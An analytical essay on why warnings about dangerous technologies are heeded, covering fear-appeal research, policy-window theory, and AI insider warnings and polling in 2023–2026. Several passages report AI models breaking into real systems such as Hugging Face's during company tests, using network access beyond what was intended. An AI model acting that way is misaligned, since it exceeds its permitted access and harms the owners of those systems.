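Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Anonymity protected them, but it also prevented readers from checking their expertise or seeing what they were risking. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name. He was still there in September 2026, when he said in a video for the public that the chance of AI causing human extinction was at least 10 per cent.

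OpenAI had dropped its terms before the letter was published, so the letter cannot be credited with ending them. California later protected some employees who report serious dangers, but Congress had passed nothing comparable by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging it to strengthen the bills it was considering. The next month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus on AI rules was elusive and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

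Kokotajlo and Coxon were convincing partly because speaking could cost them a fortune. Legal protection would remove that risk, and with it this evidence of a speaker's sincerity. It would probably still help, because current employees could sign their names, and a dozen named experts with up-to-date knowledge should be harder to dismiss than one person who has resigned.

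## Does a concrete danger, or a concrete request, make a warning more effective?

Bill Joy described in detail how self-copying machines could destroy the living world, but he never specified which research he wanted people to give up. The March 2023 letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but was vague about how such a model might cause a catastrophe.

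Both warnings were concrete, but in different ways. Joy described a chain of events leading from the technology to harm. The 2023 organisers made a request that particular laboratories could carry out, and outsiders could at least ask whether the laboratories had done so.

### What the warners described and asked for

A more recent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", made a milder request. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published it on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down in case the technology got ahead of the people building it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

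The table classifies this letter and the main earlier warnings. The entries are rough judgements, and knowing the outcomes may have coloured them.

| Warning | Path to harm | Request | Cost of complying | Who had to agree | Furthest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, secrecy, 1939 | Clear | Withhold papers on neutrons | Delayed credit | A few laboratories | Changed conduct, for weeks |
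| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Clear | Support uranium research | Low at first | One government | Institutional action |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Clear | Offer Japan detailed terms before using the bomb | Perhaps a longer war | One president | Endorsement by colleagues |
| Berg, 1974 | Clear | Defer two kinds of experiment | Months of delay | One small field | Changed conduct |
| Joy, 2000 | Clear | Give up unspecified research | Very high | Everyone | Endorsement of the danger |
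| Pause letter, March 2023 | Vague | Stop training larger models for six months | High | All leading laboratories | Endorsement |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Nothing definite | Almost none | Nobody in particular | Institutional action |
| Superintelligence ban, October 2025 | Vague | Prohibit development | Very high | All leading states and companies | Endorsement |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Partial | Help develop tools for slowing AI | Low | One government, then others | Endorsement |

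A warning can describe a specific way that harm could happen without proving that it would. Biologists in 1974 could picture a gut bacterium that carried tumour genes, but Grace notes that they often called the risks speculative or complained about the lack of evidence. Some of the counterarguments were just as speculative. Bernard Davis, for example, argued that recombinant organisms posed no risk to the public because they would be at a disadvantage in natural selection.

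### How people respond to frightening messages

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte set out a theory of why some of these messages fail, called the extended parallel process model. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) applied the model to environmental and technological hazards.

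According to the model, people who receive such a message first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. Witte calls these response efficacy and self-efficacy.

Somebody who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will put on sunscreen, which Witte calls controlling the danger. Someone equally afraid who thinks it is too late will control the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk or deciding that the message is manipulative. People switch at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the remedy. If they have only moderate confidence, describing a worse danger should therefore help up to that point and then backfire.

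People tend to ignore even a simple request if they do not feel threatened. In 1988 American health officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and easy, and no industry objected to it. Few people tested, because most thought their own homes were safer than average.

Witte thinks risk messages often leave out the remedy. She cites a poll taken in France after the Chernobyl disaster, when European governments were offering reassurance about the risk. Among people living near two nuclear power stations, 11 per cent wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

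Witte's model fits the reception of Joy's essay fairly well, since he described a catastrophe and offered a remedy, relinquishment, that most readers thought hopeless. But the model is easy to misuse. Max More and Ray Kurzweil gave reasons for rejecting relinquishment, and calling those reasons a way of controlling fear would avoid answering them. Witte also counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, but protesting may be the most practical response to the danger for people who can't make a reactor safe themselves. The frightened residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a council with the power to act, and it banned recombinant DNA research for a few months.

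### What 248 samples found

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none.

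The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so a typical person in the frightened group ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

| Kind of message | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 92 | 0.43 |
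| Did not say so | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
| Stressed both severity and personal risk | 78 | 0.39 |
| Stressed severity only | 125 | 0.23 |
| Had one specific target | 182 | 0.30 |
| Had several unspecific targets | 35 | 0.26 |

Messages that expressed confidence in a remedy were about twice as effective as those that did not. This supports a weak version of Witte's theory but contradicts the strong version, in which frightening people without offering a remedy makes matters worse. Messages without a remedy still had a positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones.

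The last two rows suggest that precision is not the main thing that makes a request effective. Telling people to sign up for one particular training course worked about as well as telling them to eat better and exercise more, and the small difference could easily be chance. People can understand a precise request and still doubt that it would help. That was much of the trouble with the six-month pause, because a laboratory could know exactly what the organisers wanted and still expect its rivals to carry on.

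Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Messages that also stressed personal risk did change behaviour. These findings bear on the May 2023 statement, whose signatories warned of extinction, the most severe harm possible, but did not say how likely it was.

These comparisons are less reliable than the overall average because most of them compare different groups of studies, and studies that mentioned a remedy may have differed in other ways too. Researchers also still disagree about whether fear appeals generally work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a long dispute in which opponents hold that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

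Changing what people do seems harder than changing what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got a vaccine, against tetanus, and adding a fear appeal to the flipchart they saw made no difference.

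### From sunscreen to governments

These numbers can't be applied directly to governments and companies, because 202 of the 248 samples were about health and only 13 were about the environment or society. The participants were 23 years old on average, and the most common topics were disease prevention and smoking.

Berg's biologists are the closest match. The head of a laboratory could postpone an experiment without anyone's permission or any repeated effort. Postponing it would also plainly work, because an organism that nobody has made cannot escape.

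Government officials are further from the experiments. Those who decide have to persuade colleagues and find money, and their own fear may have little influence on the result. Confidence in the remedy probably matters to them too, though for a different reason. They have to defend a plan to other people, as Vannevar Bush did when he took the British bomb report to Roosevelt.

For an AI company, the two kinds of efficacy come apart. It can certainly stop training its own models, but it may doubt that this would make anyone safer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" explicitly acknowledged that no single laboratory could afford to slow down alone. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everybody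 stopped.)

Witte's model predicts that people in this position will deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. Many AI executives instead describe the danger in public and continue building, which the model doesn't obviously account for. They would probably say that they control the danger through their safety research, and for some of them that may be true. But a psychological theory about individuals can't explain much of their behaviour when the main obstacle to stopping is what their competitors will do.

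### Signing and complying

Concrete warnings have not consistently done better than vague ones. Berg's letter is evidence in their favor, since it described a path to harm and named the experiments, and civilian laboratories complied fully. Szilard's petition is evidence against. It warned of an arms race and made a definite request that needed only one man's agreement, but it never reached him. The May 2023 extinction statement described no path to harm and requested nothing in particular, yet summits and institutes followed, and the more concrete pause letter did not outperform it.

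Part of this contrast arises because failure is easier to see when a request is definite. Almost any programme could count as a response to the May sentence, whereas anyone could see that no laboratory had paused. A definite request also seems necessary for the hardest kind of success, because the clearest changes in conduct, in 1939 and 1974, both followed requests to stop doing something specific.

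The results match how much people had to give up, and how many had to agree, better than they match how concrete the danger or the request was. Szilard's ban on publication, Einstein's letter and Berg's moratorium all required fairly small sacrifices and the agreement of a few people, whereas the superintelligence ban required a large sacrifice and the agreement of nearly everyone.

A statement that makes definite demands is hard to get widely endorsed, because each demand can put off people who would otherwise sign. If each one put off a tenth of the remaining potential signatories, one demand would leave 90 per cent of the original group, five would leave 59 per cent, and the thirty that Dan Hendrycks wanted to avoid would leave about 4 per cent. A statement with no demands keeps them all, but it commits them to nothing, so their signatures are little evidence of what they will do.

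Full compliance with a pause becomes less likely as more laboratories are involved. If each laboratory is 90 per cent likely to honour the pause and decides independently, the chance that all do is 81 per cent for two laboratories and about 35 per cent for ten. In practice, laboratories watch one another, so good inspection could improve these odds, and one open breach could ruin them, as Joliot-Curie's did in 1939.

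Berg largely escaped the trade-off because his signatories included the people who would have to comply, so their signatures were close to promises. This was possible because complying required little of them. The proposed ban would have required more, and the company heads who had signed the sentence about extinction did not sign it.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" attempted a middle course. It gave one named government a task and required nothing of the companies for the moment. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the letter the most important in years and was more hopeful about the future, partly because it had won this much support.

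The support may not extend to a more demanding request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the signatories as wanting tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", which leaves open who would decide when it is. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, which helps explain why his company could accept it. Still, a mild request could make a stronger one practical later. If governments developed a reliable way to check what rival laboratories were training, a company asked to pause would have less reason to think its own pause was pointless.

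### Does a warner need a remedy?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, met the opposite complaint to the one the pause organisers faced. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) criticises him for never telling people what to do. He named no project to shut down, proposed no law, and published no emails or examples of executives ignoring danger signs. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and thought the fear he stirred up would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either of his former employers, because he had revealed nothing private about them.

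The request for emails and the complaint about the missing remedy are separate. The first is a request for evidence of misconduct, which a whistleblower needs but an insider warning about a lawful activity may not. If Coxon was right, the companies were endangering everyone by doing openly what they said they were doing.

A good reply is that people who find a danger don't need to know how to fix it. A passenger who smells smoke on a ferry should tell the crew, even if she has no idea how to put out an engine fire. Requiring a remedy would also suppress warnings about unsolved dangers, which most need attention. Anthropic itself had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and according to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on the problem there, said the company was not clearly on track to get one. It would be odd to expect a solution from Coxon, who had worked on training models.

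The reply defends Coxon's right to speak, but it doesn't show that he spoke effectively. Evidence from health messages suggests that a warning without a remedy can still persuade people, though less strongly. Forlini also allows that Coxon's lack of detail may have made it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything first. Her suggestion that a more specific post might already have brought change is hard to test.

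Amodei's response is a reason to doubt that more evidence of danger would have been enough. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building. paddo concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

Coxon made one request: he urged researchers at the laboratories to "call for different conditions" before they helped to train a superintelligence whose mind nobody rigorously understood. They could act, but he left them to work out the conditions. He could have named some without knowing how to make superintelligence safe. In 1974, Berg's committee did not know how to make its experiments safe, but it still asked biologists to wait until they had met to discuss the problem.

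## How much depends on timing?

Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 contained little new. More senior people had said much the same on at least four occasions since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and his warning drew about one million views in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

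Timing is the obvious explanation for why a warning is heeded or dismissed, but it is hard to test because anyone can say afterwards that the moment was right. Research on technology and on lawmaking makes the idea specific enough to check.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change or stop a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge cited a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

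An insider who warns early could get round this dilemma by supplying the missing knowledge, but only if officials believe the warning and can still act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance they believe it is 10 per cent before the technology goes on sale, 50 per cent while the industry is growing and 90 per cent once everybody uses it, while the chance they can still act falls from 90 per cent to 50 and then to 10. Multiplying the two gives a 9 per cent chance of success early on, 25 per cent in the middle and 9 per cent at the end. A warning is most likely to succeed somewhere in the middle whenever belief grows and control shrinks at roughly this pace.

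Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had been wrong. Berg's biologists did almost exactly this. They stopped certain experiments without any evidence of harm, which they could justify because a few months' delay would set research back only slightly. The National Institutes of Health later relaxed its rules as evidence came in. Joy's warning was just as early, but he wanted people to give up whole lines of research permanently, which is a lot to ask on thin evidence. Szilard's warnings of 1945 came late, when James Byrnes was already wondering how to account to Congress for the two billion dollars spent on the bomb.

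AI doesn't fit the dilemma perfectly. A law against training more powerful models would let people keep using the present ones, so control could still cause customers little disruption long after the technology had spread. It would cost investors more, because they are paying for growth. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

### Problems, proposals and politics

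The political scientist John Kingdon spent the late 1970s interviewing officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of one another. Specialists may work for years on a proposal for a problem that nobody in power cares about, or have no workable proposal for one that alarms everyone. Policy changes when somebody brings the three together during a usually brief opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window.

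On this account, a warner only points out a problem. Somebody else must have a bill ready, and the president and Congress must be willing to enact it. Szilard's appeal for secrecy, for example, was more successful in 1940 than in 1939 partly because Europe was by then at war.

A focusing event can open a policy window. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He compared the attention Congress paid to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 had the clearest effect. Congress had argued about oil-spill legislation for well over a decade, and it passed a law the year after the wreck. Hurricanes led to much less new policy, which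 Birkland attributed partly to the lack of an organised group pressing for it.

The predictions below are extrapolations from the work of Kingdon and Birkland, who were not writing about insider warnings, and of Collingridge, who was writing about technology in general.

| When the warning comes | Collingridge | Kingdon | Focusing events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before commercial growth | Stopping is cheap but evidence is thin, so only modest requests succeed | Few officials see a problem, and few proposals exist | Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the warner has only arguments |
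| During growth | Evidence and costs are both rising, and a warning has its best chance | Proposals exist, and a window may open briefly | An early accident helps if organised groups are ready to use it |
| After growth | The harm is plain, but control is slow and expensive | Only a large political change is likely to open a window | A disaster may bring safety rules but seldom ends the technology |

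Kingdon's theory is the hardest of these to test, because people often recognise a policy window only after a law has passed. To test it fairly, researchers have to look for the three ingredients before the outcome is known.

### Similar AI warnings from 2014 to 2023

In May 2014 Stuart Russell wrote in the *Independent* with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The following February Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up investment firm, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The main results came from private action. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, and at the end of 2015 he and Altman helped found OpenAI. In October 2016 the White House concluded in a report on AI that long-term worries about superintelligent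 machines "should have little impact on current policy".

Russell signed the March 2023 letter and Altman signed the May statement. Both had made roughly the same claim before, but this time governments responded with summits, testing institutes and an executive order. The difference is hard to explain by who gave the warnings or what they claimed, although Altman did have much more standing by 2023, as the head of the company that had released ChatGPT.

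However, a warning may do better later simply because there are better reasons to believe it, so this comparison doesn't show that the public mood was decisive. ChatGPT made politicians more interested in AI, but it was also evidence for the warnings. In 2014 a sceptic could reasonably say that nobody had built anything resembling a general intelligence, and that reply was weaker by 2023.

Reception did not improve steadily after that, either. Leike and Sharma both spoke when AI was more capable and more widely used than in spring 2023, yet neither had nearly as much effect as Hinton. The reaction of September 2026 followed several months in which many other things had gone wrong.

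### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. About a week later Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own models breaking into real systems during tests. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, as Huamani (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

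The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, and by September roughly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies had signed it. It proposed that governments support tools to slow AI development. In Kingdon's terms, it was an attempt to attach this proposal to a problem that the companies' disclosures had just made visible. The letter attracted many eminent supporters but no political reaction as large as the one that followed Coxon's post six weeks later.

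Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that incidents like the Hugging Face breach helped prompt Coxon to speak, though he stressed that the problem was broader.

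Coxon gave up equity that had not yet vested. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before he would have owned the shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. His sacrifice was real, but it differed from Daniel Kokotajlo's in 2024, because Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned.

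Reports of the size of Coxon's audience vary, partly because they use different measures. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, whereas Lichtenberg gave a similar figure for views over several days. The Next Web later cited 150 million views. One person can account for several views, and a view may last only a second, so the number of people who read the warning was probably much smaller.

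Evan Hubinger supported Coxon early on and gave an estimate of the risk, and other colleagues soon added their own accounts. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate". His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had run safety at the American government's AI testing centre, thought a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control might come very soon. OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its non-profit foundation. Julie Steele, a member of OpenAI's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

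### The reaction in Washington

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic should not sell shares until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. News broke the same week that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was leading an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and wider allegations about AI's risks.

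Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as a well-written tweet that gathered every existing fear. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could limit the harm. At the time, his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving its classified work to other companies. On 14 September President Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax".

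Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House of Representatives disagreed. In a letter to the leaders of both parties, released on 16 September, they asked the House to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". One of their complaints, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026), was that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. There were already dozens of bipartisan bills on these subjects. But the House was about to recess until after the November elections, and the Speaker had cancelled the last day of votes.

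Kingdon's account fits this episode well. Coxon and the companies' own disclosures had identified a problem, and members of Congress had written many proposals, but the president denied that anything needed solving and House members were going home. By mid-September the warning had received attention and endorsement. An investigation is a step towards institutional action, but not yet a rule, a programme or a budget. Further progress depended mostly on the interests behind a Senate bill, which opponents blocked, and those behind an agreement between the White House and AI companies.

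Many security experts accepted that the break-ins were serious without seeing them as the start of a catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that these had generally been "security incidents". He declined to predict the future and granted that aligning AI with what people want looked much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger was software accessing systems it shouldn't, he thought better security practice was a more attainable first step. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, worried about cyberattacks and disinformation but knew of no realistic scenario for human extinction.

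Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, pointed out that defenders developed existing methods against human attackers, who have to sleep, whereas thousands of AI agents working together could probe a network continuously. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents after finding a fourth case. In July it had mainly blamed operational mistakes, since staff had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. In September it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which had led them to use that connection.

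This dispute matters for the theory of focusing events because people can agree that an event is alarming but disagree about what it reveals. The break-ins were as good an argument for stricter network security as for slowing down AI. In August, more than a hundred organisations, including Anthropic, Trail of Bits and HackerOne, had already signed a letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence. The ten representatives asked for oversight, security and transparency but did not call for a pause. An incident can therefore help a warner get heard while mainly benefiting people with narrower proposals.

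### Did the warning change public opinion?

Pollsters ran many surveys that September, and most found that the public was worried about AI. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48 per cent to 31.

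In the Quinnipiac University Poll results of 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

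Each of these results is a single measurement, so none shows a change. Comparing them with an earlier poll doesn't show one either, because the questions differed. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll run by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The figures of 63 per cent in Politico's poll and 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's are much higher, but somebody who sees a moderate risk of extinction doesn't necessarily think it likely, and people can be concerned about something they consider improbable.

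An October 2025 poll by Yahoo and YouGov found that most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*. That share is higher than the later 27 per cent, but fear probably did not collapse in the months between. "One day" is a very long time, and the two polls used different questions and different groups of people.

Only polls that repeat the same question can show a change in opinion. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025) give later results for that question. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's March figure. Pew Research Center (2026)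 asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| Series | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | 46% |
| | November–December 2024 (1,110 adults) | 36% |
| | March 2025 | 37% |
| | 27–30 June 2025 (1,112 adults) | 43% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | April 2025 | 44% |
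| | March 2026 | 55% |
| | September 2026 | 53% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 9–15 June 2025 | 50% |
| | 22–28 June 2026 (3,488 adults) | 52% |

Fear of extinction was ten points lower at the end of 2024 than in April 2023, so the alarm of that spring evidently did not last. Fear then rose six points between March and June 2025, without any warning as prominent as Coxon's. Each of these smaller polls has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is nearly six (√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7), and the rise only just exceeds it. A similar rise in September 2026 would therefore have been weak evidence that Coxon had changed anybody's mind.

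That month, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 per cent to 44. The nineteen-point rise among liberals is too large to be noise, but it took place over three years that included the break-ins, a change of president and a great deal of progress in AI, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of one week in September. The split between liberals and conservatives suggests that people were responding partly to politics. If Coxon did alarm some conservatives, something else must have reassured about as many.

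Of the three series, only Quinnipiac's has national figures from before and after Coxon's resignation, and it shows no rise. This is mild evidence that the public did not turn against AI in general, but the earlier poll was six months old and the question was about daily life. Someone could expect AI to improve daily life and still expect it to go badly wrong later. To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about extinction in late August and again in mid-September.

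He may have affected priorities more than beliefs. In Jain's poll, only 6 per cent of voters had ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters did not rank it even though they thought it would probably end humanity. Politicians respond to what voters care about most, so an increase in the share who ranked AI could have mattered more than an increase in the share who thought it would probably end humanity. By October, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). These figures also lack an earlier measurement for comparison.

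### Why did this warning spread?

Giving up equity probably helped Coxon seem sincere, but it can't explain the size of his audience. Kokotajlo had risked his equity too, but Lichtenberg does not list him among the notable departures. The public was also fairly willing to believe people who had given up nothing. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products.

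His colleagues' agreement is a better candidate, because it was unusual and came early. Hubinger endorsed the warning within an hour and a half, too soon to have been just joining a crowd of 100 million. A senior safety researcher publicly agreeing that his employer's product might kill everyone is a much stranger story than a former employee arguing with a company. Later endorsements are weaker evidence, since some of those people may have spoken only because the post was already famous.

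Lichtenberg puts most weight on the public's growing dislike of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI requires. Several trackers found that majorities turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in one survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. Hinton could not draw on such hostility in 2023. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and got about a million views. People can also resent their electricity bill without fearing extinction, and Pew's measure of general concern rose by only two points in the year to June. The backlash probably did more to make politicians willing to criticise AI companies than to make the public afraid of AI.

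The audience is also hard to explain by the break-ins, because the July letter came much closer in time to the first disclosures and had far more signatories, yet drew no comparable reaction. The break-ins explain the response in Congress much better. Hawley was investigating a particular breach, and the ten representatives based their case on what the companies had disclosed. Coxon had revealed no new incident for them to cite.

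The remaining factor is chance, which is easy to underrate. Lichtenberg cites research by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. This can happen as easily with a false claim as with a true one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right or that his case was better than Sharma's.

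Small differences in how often people share a post can also produce enormous differences in its audience. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 readers, and each reader brings in an average of 0.9 new ones. Its total audience will be a million (100,000 divided by 1 − 0.9). If each reader brings in 0.999, the audience will be 100 million, so an 11 per cent increase in sharing multiplies the audience by a hundred. Real sharing is messier, but when each reader brings in almost one new reader, a good phrase or one well-timed endorsement could account for most of the gap between Sharma and Coxon.

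An experiment with pop songs gives some idea of how much luck matters. In the study, reported in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided some 14,000 visitors to a music website into separate groups and let most of them see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Luck probably also plays a large part in which warnings are heeded when insiders have similar credentials and make similar arguments.

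## Are warnings heeded only when they suit industry or government?

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The same day, one senator blocked a bill that would have made several precautions compulsory. A cynic would say most warnings end this way, because governments and companies act on them only in ways that suit themselves.

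The cynic's claim is that a body with the power to act will heed a warning if it expects to gain by acting, and dismiss it otherwise. The gain could be money, votes, military strength or escape from something worse. This definition is so broad that anyone can find a gain behind any decision after the event. A fair test has to establish what a body wanted before it responded, and then check whether its response changed when its interests did.

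### The state and the bomb

The atomic bomb seems to fit the claim well. In 1939 the American government acted on a warning that came with the offer of a weapon, and in 1945 it rejected warnings that would have meant holding the weapon back.

The claim explains timing less well. The U.S. government had nearly as much reason to want a bomb before Germany in 1940 as in late 1941, but it spent very little until the British report gave it better evidence. Congress also gave civilians control of atomic energy in 1946, although the military wanted to keep it. The claim could be defended by saying that Congress gained power this way, but a similar defense could be made whatever Congress did.

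### Biologists who wanted to govern themselves

Berg's moratorium is harder to explain as serving industry or government, because nobody powerful had an obvious reason to want it. The biologists who stopped work lost months of research, and Congress had no bill on the subject for them to head off. Stanley Cohen even had a reason not to sign, since according to Yi he had described his technique to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared.

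Self-interest explains the safety guidelines much better, because fear of outside regulation had helped win agreement on them. Grace points out that guidelines suited the biologists better than regulations because scientists would write them and could relax them quickly as the risks subsided. The biologists gained by acting only because they expected Congress or the public to act if they didn't.

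### Why Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA

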